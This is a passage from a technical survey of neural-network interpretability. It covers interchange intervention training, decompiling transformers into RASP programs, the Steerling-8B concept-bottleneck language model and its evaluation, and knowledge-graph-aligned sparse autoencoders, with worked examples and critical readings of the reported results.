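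The counterfactual labels are easy to produce if the high-level model is a program, since a computer can run it on as many pairs as needed. For tasks such as judging sarcasm, nobody has such a program. Muratore and Mathis found that doing without correct answers lowered IIA on Gemma-2-2B by only 0.9 points (from 90.2% to 89.3%), but they were locating a variable in a frozen model. IIT can't do without them in the same way, because it uses the labels to determine how the network changes.

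The guarantee covers only the interventions on which the loss is zero. The digit network trained without swaps between corners passed 99.5% of swaps on training images but only 16.9% on test images. Training with the basic loss also changes only one variable at a time, so it does not guarantee the right result when two change together.

### Learning from interventions without a causal model

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) proposes self-interventional learning, which needs no high-level model. The system switches off its own components, records how much its output changes, and trains a predictor to estimate the effects of interventions it has not tried. In the main tests, the system was a fixed artificial circuit with 24 components, and the predictor was a separate regression program that was given no information about the components' roles.

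Some components came in redundant pairs, where losing either one does little harm but losing both does a lot. We can measure this as

J = C(both) − C(first) − C(second)

where C is the size of the change in output. J is large and positive for a redundant pair. The method found redundant pairs far better than simply adding the two separate effects, with an average precision of 0.54 compared with 0.01. It failed to find pairs that work only together. Increasing the number of pairs tested from 4 to 56 more than halved the prediction error, from 0.034 to 0.015. Still, most pairs in these circuits do not interact, and across all the untested pairs simple addition was more accurate than the learned predictor.

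With IIT, a person names the variables and trains the network to fit them. Tomaszewski's learner identifies its components only by numbers such as U07. It can detect that two of them back each other up, but not that either represents a birth city or a carry. The method therefore avoids imposing a false causal model, but it gives no explanation in human concepts.

### Generative language models

Published uses of IIT on generative language models are still small in scale. The transformers in *InterpBench* mostly run one short algorithm each, and the largest generative model in the studies above is CAuSE's GPT-2 small, where the swaps are in the classifier heads. With larger models, researchers mostly use swaps to train a component added to the model. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses them to learn a non-linear map of features, much as distributed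 alignment search learns a rotation.

The nearest recent work on larger models trains them to explain themselves, using changed inputs instead of swapped hidden states. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to report which features of an input had influenced their answer, and derived the correct reports from how models behaved when those features changed. Even when the reports came from an earlier version of the model, or from a similar model in another family, the trained model's explanations often matched its own current behaviour better than the behaviour of the model that supplied the reports. This suggests that the models did more than imitate their training examples, but it does not show which internal computation produced the answer or the explanation.

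*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes similar training for Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers inserted a word into the input and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. They counted only variants of that word, so they could miss a synonym. They compared the explanations with the models' decisions from before training and did not measure how much training changed those decisions.

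## Extracting readable programs from trained transformers

Distributed alignment search and interchange intervention training both start from an algorithm that someone has already proposed. Some researchers now try instead to decompile transformers, translating the weights into a program and shortening it until a person can read it. Programmers use decompilers in a similar way, to turn machine code back into readable code when they don't have the source. Decompiling a transformer is meant to recover a program that is already there, whereas systems that run symbolic code inside a language model add one.

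### A programming language that mirrors the transformer

Decompilation needs a language whose instructions match what the parts of a transformer do. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed one, called RASP, in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP program works on sequences of the same length as the input, using three main kinds of operation:

- An elementwise operation changes the value at each position independently of the other positions, as an MLP does.
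- "Select" compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition, which corresponds to the pattern of attention.
- "Aggregate" averages the values at the marked positions, which corresponds to the output of attention.

Two lines are enough to reverse a word:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

Here "indices" numbers the positions from 0. In "hey", position 0 gets 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, so the first line selects position 2 for it and the second line copies the "y" from there, giving "yeh" overall. A program that counts how often each letter appears is just as short. For each position, it selects all positions with the same letter and counts them, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 for "hello". RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

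Turning a program into a network is easier than the reverse. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select–aggregate pair into an attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. It then arranges these parts in layers so that each comes after the parts it depends on. One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are x, which is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 for "xacx". The compiled network has a hidden state of 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the current token is an x, and one holds the running fraction.

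Like the transformers in *InterpBench*, a compiled network is useful for testing interpretability methods, but the compiler gives every variable its own directions in the hidden state, so there is no superposition to untangle. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) used pairs of compiled weights and programs to train a model that translates the weights back into programs, but ordinary training does not produce such a tidy layout. According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Friedman and colleagues (2023) instead restricted the transformer itself so that it could only implement readable programs, which does not help with networks already trained in the normal way.

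### Translating the weights exactly

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) decompiles ordinary transformers built like GPT-2 into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP in which attention can be spread unevenly over positions, as in a real transformer. D-RASP programs start from two variables. At each position, "token" has a 1 for the token there and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, and "pos" has a 1 for that position and a 0 for every other position.

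The first hidden state at position i is

hᵢ = E·tokenᵢ + P·posᵢ

where the columns of E and P are the vectors the network has learned for tokens and positions. An attention head scores how strongly position i should attend to position j by computing hᵢᵀQᵀKhⱼ, where Q and K are learned matrices. If we substitute the sum for h, the score splits into four terms, one for each combination of token and position. The term that involves only tokens is

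tokenᵢᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) tokenⱼ

The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry shows how strongly one token attends to another, so we can read the matrix without knowing what the hidden state's coordinates mean. Later layers add more variables, and the translation expands their scores in the same way.

The obstacle is layer normalisation, a step that rescales the hidden state before each attention layer and MLP:

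(x − x̄)γ / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here x̄ is the mean of the hidden state's entries and σ² is their variance, ε is a small constant, and γ and β are learned. Because σ² depends on the whole hidden state, the sum no longer splits into separate terms. Huang and colleagues replace the formula with (x − x̄)γ′ + β, where γ′ is the same for every input. They prove that if this replacement changes nothing, the D-RASP program computes exactly what the network does. In practice, the replacement has to change the outputs very little, which is true of only some networks.

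### Shortening the program

The exact program is usually far too long to read. It has 56 lines for a network with one layer of four attention heads, and 16,201,616 for a network with four such layers. Each extra layer in these networks multiplies the number of variables by ten. The number of "select" lines grows with the square of the number of variables, so the program eventually becomes about a hundred times longer with each layer. By the same formula, the program for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would have about 6 × 10³² lines.

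The researchers therefore never write out the full program. They first prune connections between whole components, each of which stands for many lines. They then separate and prune the remaining paths, and finally prune individual terms of the attention scores. They choose what to cut with trainable gates, which balance the number of connections left against the change in the network's output. Next, they try to replace each remaining matrix or MLP with a standard operation from a small library, such as "same token" or "previous position". They count the decompilation as a success if the program matches the network at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs.

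On the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program shrank to the same three lines. These lines average the "token" variable over the string, use the averages as scores for the possible answers, and turn the scores into a prediction.

Another network, with two layers of one head each, learned to copy a list of numbers in which none occurs twice. Without its special rules for the start and end of the list, the extracted program is:

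```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k == q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k == q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits = project(inp=a2, op=(inp == out))
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

In each "select", q is the position that receives information and k is the position that supplies it. The first two lines store the preceding token at every position. The next two find the position whose preceding token equals the current token, and fetch the token there. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has already written 14, 23. The current token is 23, and 6 follows 23 in the original list, so the program outputs 6.

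Researchers had already found this pattern, called an induction head, in language models and had suggested that transformers use it to copy. Huang and colleagues recovered it from the weights without anyone proposing it for this network. The library did contain the two operations an induction head needs, but the same patterns were visible when they only simplified and rounded the matrices.

Most programs are harder to read than this one. Across all programs, library operations replaced 34% of the "select" matrices, 30% of the matrices that produce output scores, and 19% of the MLPs. The rest are tables of numbers or small networks that a person has to interpret. For example, one table in the sorting program gives the most weight to numbers slightly larger than the current one. The researchers worked out what the MLP does with the result by looking at sample inputs and outputs.

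Because its variables come from the weights, such a program is better evidence about the network's computation than a guessed algorithm with the same outputs. But like circuit analysis, the pruning shows only that the remaining parts are sufficient, and the 90% threshold applies only to outputs. An interchange intervention would be a natural further test, because we can use the copying program to locate a1 in the network and to predict what should happen if we give a1 its value from another list.

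### Success and failure on longer inputs

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, developed the idea that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if a short RASP program solves the task. If the transformers that handle longer inputs really contain short programs, they should be the ones that can be decompiled. Huang and colleagues trained networks on 11 algorithmic problems and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. The networks had one, two or four layers and hidden states of 16 to 256 numbers. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and test inputs had up to 150.

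| Tasks | Best network generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Best network did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic problems | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The five networks that generalised but could not be decompiled all relied on the original layer normalisation. One of them recognised brackets nested up to three deep, although the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve.

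Generalisation and decompilation are less closely linked in a second set of results, for which the researchers trained ten networks on each of the eight algorithmic problems, using different random starting weights. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalised and 56 could be decompiled, but the two groups were not identical. For one problem, two networks were decompiled although none generalised, while for another, all ten generalised but only seven were decompiled.

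Part of the link also comes from the test itself, which requires the program to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including lengths at which a network that doesn't generalise gives erratic answers. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens and poor on the longest inputs. When the program only had to match on the shorter inputs, they could decompile three of the six. They still could not decompile the other three, so the computation in those networks seems tangled even where the answers are right.

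Networks with the same accuracy can also use different algorithms, and so can one network at different points in its training. One network learned to copy strings in which single tokens repeat but no pair of neighbouring tokens does. Its accuracy was close to 100% both at step 3,300 and at the end of training. At step 3,300, it matched the current token and the one before it separately and added the two results. By the end, an MLP combined three neighbouring tokens into one code, and the network matched those codes instead.

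### Deciding whether two networks share an algorithm

Extracting and comparing two programs can reveal such a difference, but only if both decompilations succeed. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva propose a test that doesn't require extracting a program. Since a single network can fit more than one algorithm, they compare sets of networks instead of individual descriptions. They consider two algorithms equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

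Nobody can list all those networks, so the test samples them. It makes a variant of the first network by changing components that do not matter for the task, which should leave the algorithm intact. It then asks whether the first network's hidden states are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the second network. Two sets of hidden states are close if a linear map can predict each from the other. The test does the same starting from the second network, and repeats both comparisons n times. If s is the number of comparisons in which a network is closer to its own variant, the score is

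congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the networks share an algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, which gives s = n and a score of 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, s = 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP programs for it, four that begin by sorting the list and two that look for duplicates by comparing or counting. They compiled the programs and used strict interchange intervention training to make 100 networks from each that were more realistic than the compiled ones, with two to six layers and hidden states of 32 to 2,048 numbers. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting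 group and 0.01 between that group and the other two programs. The score therefore reflected how similar the algorithms were, as well as whether they were identical. This was a favourable case, though, because the training had pushed all the networks made from one program to represent the same variables.

They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, where the model must name the person who receives something. Earlier studies had found one mechanism in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in one family also share their training data and much of their design, which could itself make their hidden states similar. If the result holds up, researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply what they learn to Pythia-2.8B,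 which is over 17 times larger. They would still have to find the algorithm in the small model, because congruity does not identify it.

### Language models trained on ordinary text

The decompiled networks have at most four layers, and each learned a single formal task. Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP or any other programming language. Huang and colleagues also think a whole language model is unlikely to be reducible to a short program, because its training text is so varied. They think it plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks, and induction heads are some evidence for this, but extracting such programs is still future work.

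Pruning in stages avoids the problem of the initial program's enormous length, but it produces a short program only if a small part of the network is enough for the task. Most of the small networks that could not be decompiled still needed many of their connections, even when the researchers kept the original layer normalisation. A faithful program for a language model might similarly be too long for anyone to follow.

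The individual lines would also be much larger. For a vocabulary of 150 numbers, a table of how strongly each token attends to every token has 22,500 entries. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the same table would have about 2.5 billion entries. The code for three neighbouring tokens, which has one entry for every possible triple, would need more than 10¹⁴ entries.

The method also assumes GPT-2's way of encoding positions, which most current models don't use, and it requires linear layer normalisation. Baroni and colleagues showed in 2025 that language models can be fine-tuned to work without the usual nonlinear kind with little loss of performance. However, the extracted program would then describe the fine-tuned model, which may not compute everything as the original did.

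Arithmetic would be an obvious task to try, since interventions have already partly shown how Llama adds. The small networks offer little guidance, because the one trained on binary addition solved only half of the problems even at the lengths it had trained on, and it could not be decompiled.

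## Language models with a layer of named concepts

Decompiling starts with a finished network and looks for its variables. A concept bottleneck model has named variables from the start, because its designers choose a list of concepts and make the prediction pass through them. Koh and colleagues formalised the design in 2020. One part of the network, φ, turns the input x into concept values c, and another part, ψ, predicts the answer y from those values alone:

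c = φ(x), y = ψ(c)

A network that identifies birds, for example, might first estimate "yellow beak" and "black wings" and then choose a species. Training it requires labels for both the concepts and the species. If ψ is linear, each species' score is a weighted sum of the concept values. Someone who notices that the network has wrongly detected a yellow beak can correct that value and get a new prediction.

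This design often lowers accuracy. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that a strict bottleneck may discard information that the task needs but the concepts do not cover. The problem is worse for networks that generate text or pictures, since no list of concepts covers everything that text or pictures can contain. Ismail and colleagues (2024) therefore added an unsupervised channel u, whose units have no labels, so that y = ψ(c, u). They also penalised the network when the directions of the unlabelled units overlapped with those of the named concepts. Gao and colleagues say such hybrids trade some fidelity for capability, because part of the prediction no longer passes through named concepts.

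Steerling-8B applies the hybrid design to a general language model with 8 billion parameters. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. The company Guide Labs released the model in February 2026 with the announcement *Steerling-8B*, and its researchers described it in full in August (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026).

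### From documents to 33,732 concepts

A concept layer for general text needs a very long list of concepts, and text labelled with them. Madsen and colleagues found no suitable list, so they built one with a pipeline called Atlas:

1. They sampled 6.6 million documents and cut them into 44 million chunks, mostly of about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code.
2. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, wrote 10–15 tags for each chunk, covering its topic, purpose and tone. A passage about fishing in a Pokémon cartoon got "anime", "lure-use" and "lighthearted", among others. This produced 14 million distinct tags.
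3. They grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. They dropped about 17,000 clusters that Mistral rated as incoherent.
4. Mistral gave each remaining cluster a name and a one-sentence description. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts.

They then added 126 labels for tone, references to demographic groups, and topics relevant to AI alignment, for a total of 33,732. To label the full training text, they trained a much smaller model on 2.3 million of the chunks and ran it on 11 billion chunks, or about 1.5 trillion tokens.

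Many of these labels fit only loosely. On chunks held back from training, Mistral gave the small model's labels an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5. A score of 2 counted as a success, although the instructions to Mistral defined 2 as a weak or tangential connection. Mistral was also judging labels derived from its own tags and names. People rated small samples from earlier stages of the pipeline about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did, which is some reassurance that its scores were not inflated.

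A separate human study tested the names. For each of 100 concepts, the researchers listed the words with the highest lift:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "oven" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks about baking and 0.01% of all words, its lift is 20. Nine people saw only these lists, wrote their own names for them, and rated how recognisable the concepts were. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27%, and none in 17%. In a second round, eight people rated competing names for 34 of the concepts without knowing the names' source. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, the human names 3.50, and names taken from similar but different concepts 2.72. Mistral is evidently good at naming groups of related words, but the lists came from labelled text rather than from Steerling's hidden states, so the study does not test whether the model's internal variables match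 their names.

### Splitting a prediction into concepts

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in over many forward passes, most confident predictions first, instead of writing one token after another. Its 32 layers otherwise resemble those of an ordinary transformer. The concept module comes after the last layer, just before the matrix that turns the hidden state into logits, the scores from which the model computes each token's probability.

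The module reads the hidden state h and calculates an activation between 0 and 1 for every named concept, and for another 101,196 concepts without names. Each concept also has a direction that the model learned in training. The module then writes the hidden state as a sum:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Here kᵢ and Kᵢ are the activation and direction of a named concept, uⱼ and Uⱼ are those of an unnamed one, and the residual ε is whatever remains. The logit of a token y is the product of h with that token's vector W_y, so it splits in the same way:

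ℓ_y = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

The final model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones, so each logit is the sum of at most 160 concept contributions and a residual.

Suppose the model is completing "Add two cups of", and its hidden state has only two dimensions, with h = (3, 1). The token "flour" has the vector (1, 1) and "cement" has (1, −0.5). With made-up concepts, the split could be:

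| Part | Share of the hidden state | Logit of "flour" | Logit of "cement" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Baking", 0.9 × (2, 1) | (1.8, 0.9) | 2.7 | 1.35 |
| "Building materials", 0.1 × (1, −2) | (0.1, −0.2) | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| An unnamed concept, 0.8 × (1, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Residual | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 4.0 | 2.5 |

If these were the only two tokens, "flour" would have a probability of 82%. Removing "baking" lowers the logits to 1.3 and 1.15, and the probability of "flour" to 54%. We can calculate this from the table without running the model again. "Baking" also raises the logit of "cement". Since probabilities depend only on differences between logits, "baking" contributes 2.7 − 1.35 = 1.35 to the choice of "flour" over "cement".

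This calculation holds the residual fixed. If we recalculated the residual after removing "baking", it would grow to (2.1, 1.2) and restore the original logits. Madsen and colleagues note that with the residual included, the parts always add up to the original hidden state. In ordinary use, Steerling therefore gives the same output as it would without the module. The concept values affect the output only when someone edits them, so "bottleneck" overstates the module's role.

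The exact split is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because any set of directions, even random ones, gives an exact split if we include the residual, which is whatever is left over. A sparse autoencoder does too, if we add its reconstruction error. Steerling differs because in some training steps the parts do not add up to h. The researchers randomly dropped out the residual at a rate of 10%, later 30%, so that the model would learn to predict without it. Removing it altogether from a model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, from about 36% to 31%, so they kept it.

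### Training the concept module

The labels show that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not at which token. The researchers therefore combined the activations k_t at the chunk's masked tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

k_chunk = 1 − Π (1 − k_t)

For three tokens with activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, this probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. The first of the loss's four terms compares it with the label. The second trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what is left of the hidden state after subtracting the correct named concepts. The third penalises correlations between the named and unnamed parts, and the fourth is the usual loss for predicting text.

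The text-prediction loss could also lead the model to store information in the named concepts that their labels don't describe. To limit this, the researchers replaced the model's concept values with the correct ones at every step early in training, and later at half of the steps. When they reduced this share to zero in a smaller model, its predictions were no worse, but its concept directions matched their names much less well (about 2.6 out of 5 compared with 3.7). Because correct labels aren't available when people use Steerling, the researchers also reduced the share to zero for it, but only in a final stage called mid-training.

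### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training produces explanations that meet five conditions:

- **Nativeness:** the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- **Agreement:** the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention on the output, within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model's training has prepared it for the intervention.
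- **Interpretation:** the description of each variable accurately states what it encodes.
- **Coverage:** the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The definition applies to a particular kind of explanation and a particular set of interventions, not to the whole model. For example, one can measure the importance of an input word by replacing it with a mask. This is valid for Steerling because masked words appeared throughout its training, whereas most language models are never trained on text with missing words.

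For the concept split, agreement is exact if we edit the concept module in a single forward pass and leave the residual alone. Nativeness is more debatable, since the concept values cancel out of an unedited pass. Interpretation and coverage are matters of degree, and the researchers tracked them with four measures. The predictions in this table come from curves they fitted to smaller models:

| Measure | Predicted | Steerling-8B after mid-training | After instruction tuning |
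|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting named concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between named and unnamed parts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Share of the logit from the concept module | 0.915 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between concept directions and names (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The detection error of 0.002 is little evidence of good detection, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each held-out chunk. At that rate, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.0023.

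The researchers measure coverage as the share of the logit that comes from the concept module. They add the sizes of the total named and total unnamed contributions, then divide by the same sum with the residual included. For "flour", this is (2.6 + 0.8) / (2.6 + 0.8 + 0.6) = 85%. The result would be the same if the named concepts contributed 0.8 and the unnamed ones 2.6. Steerling's 87.6% therefore does not measure how much of a prediction comes from named concepts, which a reader of the explanation would most want to know.

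Three quarters of Steerling's concepts are unnamed, although people can interpret some of them afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode characters. Users have to work out what an unnamed concept means, much as they do with a feature of a sparse autoencoder.

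The match between directions and names is more informative. For a sample of concepts, Mistral rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens whose logits its direction raises most. A rating of 4 meant that most tokens matched, with minor noise, and 3 meant that many were off-topic. The average was 3.77, which suggests that most named directions promote related words.

### Whether the cost grows with scale

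Madsen and colleagues tested the common assumption that forcing a model to use human concepts makes it less capable, and that the penalty grows with model size. They trained ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module, at sizes from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. They describe the runs as spanning three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list for the comparison range from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50.

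The penalty did not grow over this range. According to the researchers' fitted curves, ten times as much compute lowered the best achievable loss of the left-to-right models by 13% without the module and 15% with it, and that of the diffusion models by 11% and 15%. The researchers attribute the steeper improvement with the module to the fixed size of the concept list, which makes the module a large share of a small model. It accounts for about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but 4% in Steerling, and with the same list it would be under 1% in the largest current models.

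All four interpretability measures also improved with compute. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and at keeping the named and unnamed parts separate, while more training data mainly improved the match between directions and names. Compute alone explained only 50–75% of the variation between models.

Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets. Its loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 extrapolated from the small models, so its performance was fairly predictable. The researchers did not train an 8-billion-parameter model without the concept module, so this result does not show how much, if at all, the module worsened performance.

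Instead, they compared Steerling with six open models of similar size, which other organisations had trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for the other models, which is about 10% lower in relative terms. It beat LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but was far behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The gap was larger after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. Steerling then averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five of the same models.

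Some of this gap comes from how Steerling was trained rather than from its use of concepts. Its first training run contained little mathematics and masked too much of the text in its later stages. Mid-training on better data, with less masking, raised its score on school mathematics problems from 14% to 44%. The comparison supports the modest claim that a model with a concept module can be useful, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the module and how much to differences in data, compute and training method.

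### Steering with the model's own concepts

Steerling already has a direction for each concept, so researchers can steer it without estimating one first. Because they add the direction at several layers before the concept module, later layers can change its effect in ways the exact split does not predict.

At first, this worked poorly. Madsen and colleagues tested 72 random concepts, and Mistral scored each generated text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and for how well it read:

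| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before mid-training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Before mid-training, about a third of less common concepts never became active in the module, however strongly the researchers added them. Training had not included injected concepts, so the intervention failed the validity condition. During mid-training, the researchers added concept directions to the hidden state and rewarded the model for activating the right concept and writing words associated with it. Steering then expressed concepts more strongly than prompting had, but the text read less well, and the overall scores were about equal. The prompting result comes from the model before mid-training, so the comparison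 may be biased in favor of steering.

Subtracting a concept to suppress it can make words more likely if the concept contributes negatively to them. In the flour example, "building materials" contributes −0.1 to "flour", so subtracting that concept makes "flour" more likely. When the researchers subtracted "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They solved this by subtracting only the positive contributions.

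### What happens before the concept layer

The split describes the last step of a forward pass, not how the 32 layers before the module (the backbone) compute the concept values. Suppose Steerling completes "36+59=" with 95, and the split attributes most of that output to a concept called "arithmetic". That concept has a single fixed direction, so at a given activation it adds the same amount to the logit of 95 whether the sum is 36+59 or 2+2. Other concepts or the residual must therefore lead the model to choose 95 over 94. Even if one of those concepts had a suitable name, we still wouldn't know whether the backbone had carried a 1 or combined a rough sum with a last digit.

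The concept list makes this worse because it mostly describes a passage's topic. Topics can help explain why a model writes about ovens rather than concrete, but they are less useful for explaining a calculation or a decision. To find out how the backbone works, researchers would still need swaps between inputs or another method for finished networks.

### Yang's case for several readable checkpoints

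Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that a single concept layer is not enough for auditing a model that acts in the world. Yang instead proposes generative interpretability, which requires several intermediate checkpoints in each forward pass. People must be able to understand these checkpoints without a separate interpretation tool, and changing one must change the computation that follows.

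Yang illustrates this with a model that handles refund requests. The refund amount is one of its checkpoints, and a person or program can inspect and correct it before the company pays, since a mistake there is expensive. We can extend the example to show why one checkpoint may not be enough. If the model is about to refund $80 instead of the correct $40, a check on the amount could stop the payment, but it would not show whether the model had misread the price or applied the wrong rule. Separate checkpoints for the price and the rule could show which error occurred.

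Yang thinks other kinds of explanation come too late or are unreliable. A tool that analyses a finished forward pass cannot prevent its output, and a model's written reasoning may be unfaithful. Yang also thinks that making every part of a language model readable would sacrifice too much, because the network could no longer use superposition. With only a few readable checkpoints, the rest of the network could still use it.

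Yang cites *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) as evidence against a single checkpoint. Basu and colleagues replaced Steerling's predicted concept values with chosen ones, and tried other kinds of intervention on Qwen 2.5 7B. They concluded that such methods could not correct the models' errors. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix a model by editing its concepts, but it does not show that more checkpoints would help. Steerling's concepts may also have been a poor fit. Basu and colleagues describe all 33,732 of them as medical, whereas Madsen and colleagues classify only 8% under medicine.

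Yang's theoretical argument starts from Poggio's result that any function a computer can calculate efficiently can be broken down into a network of simpler steps. Yang infers that intervening on such a computation requires several checkpoints. The result makes it plausible that useful intermediate steps exist, but it is not evidence that these steps correspond to human concepts or that a trained network uses them. Several checkpoints could also share Steerling's weakness if information can bypass them.

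Yang has not built such a language model. The closest existing example in the paper is NLProlog, an older system that answers questions by building a logical proof. Each step of the proof is readable, although the system uses text embeddings, which are not, to judge whether two expressions are similar enough to match. Yang concedes three obstacles to doing this on the scale of a language model:

- Nobody has a set of symbols and rules that covers everything a language model can discuss. The Cyc project began trying to build one by hand in the 1980s and never reached that scope. Yang suggests merging the many specialised systems that already exist.
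- Most systems that combine neural networks with symbols follow a fixed sequence of steps designed for one task. A template for a whole class of tasks would be more general, but the ones that exist tend to be too simple.
- Designers have to decide which parts of a task should be symbolic. Whether a file matches its checksum is a matter of exact rules, while whether two words are near-synonyms is a matter of degree, and many tasks mix the two.

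## Knowledge graphs as labels for features and as maps of them

Steerling's concepts have names, but the model doesn't record how they are related. Knowledge graphs have both fixed names and relations, and researchers have used them with hidden states in three ways. Some label features with terms from an ontology, some write out the facts in a hidden state as a graph, and others draw a graph whose nodes are the model's own features.

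### Reserving a feature for each relation

An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without labels, so it may spread a useful concept over many features or lack it altogether. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, 2026) found that SAEs for models that handle both images and text often lack useful concepts. One solution is to decide in advance which concepts the SAE should have.

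Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGNSAE*, did this with six relations from a small ontology. They invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They trained the 12-layer version of GPT-2 to memorise the biographies and answer questions about them. Then they froze GPT-2 and trained an SAE on its hidden states at the last token of each question, just before the answer begins. The SAE has 10,000 ordinary features and six reserved slots, one per relation. Its loss is

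L = L_SAE + λ₁L_align + λ₂L_⊥ + λ₃L_val

- L_SAE is the usual SAE loss, which rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features.
- L_align trains the slots to identify the relation in the question. It converts the six activations into probabilities and takes −log of the probability of the correct relation. If the "university" slot has an activation of 3 and the other five are at 0, "university" gets e³/(e³ + 5) = 80%, and the loss is 0.22.
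- L_⊥ adds up the squared correlations between the slots and the ordinary features, to discourage the ordinary features from carrying the same information.
- L_val rewards slots that help predict the answer. For each relation, a small extra network tries to predict the answer's first token from that relation's slot alone.

The last term is hard to reduce because a single number has to distinguish between the hundreds of universities the people attended. In one comparison, L_val was still about 3.4 after training, which corresponds to a probability of about 3% for the correct token. The slots therefore seem to represent which relation the question is about, but very little of the answer.

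Training runs for 100 epochs without labels and then 500 with the full loss. When the researchers skipped the unlabelled phase, the slots identified relations about equally well, but the reconstruction error was 61% higher and the ordinary features were far less sparse.

### Reading the relation and changing it

The researchers counted how often the slot for the correct relation was the most active of the six, which they call binding. Chance would give 16.7%. They also tried to swap relations by steering with another slot's direction. A swap counted as successful only if GPT-2 then gave the correct answer for the same person and the new relation.

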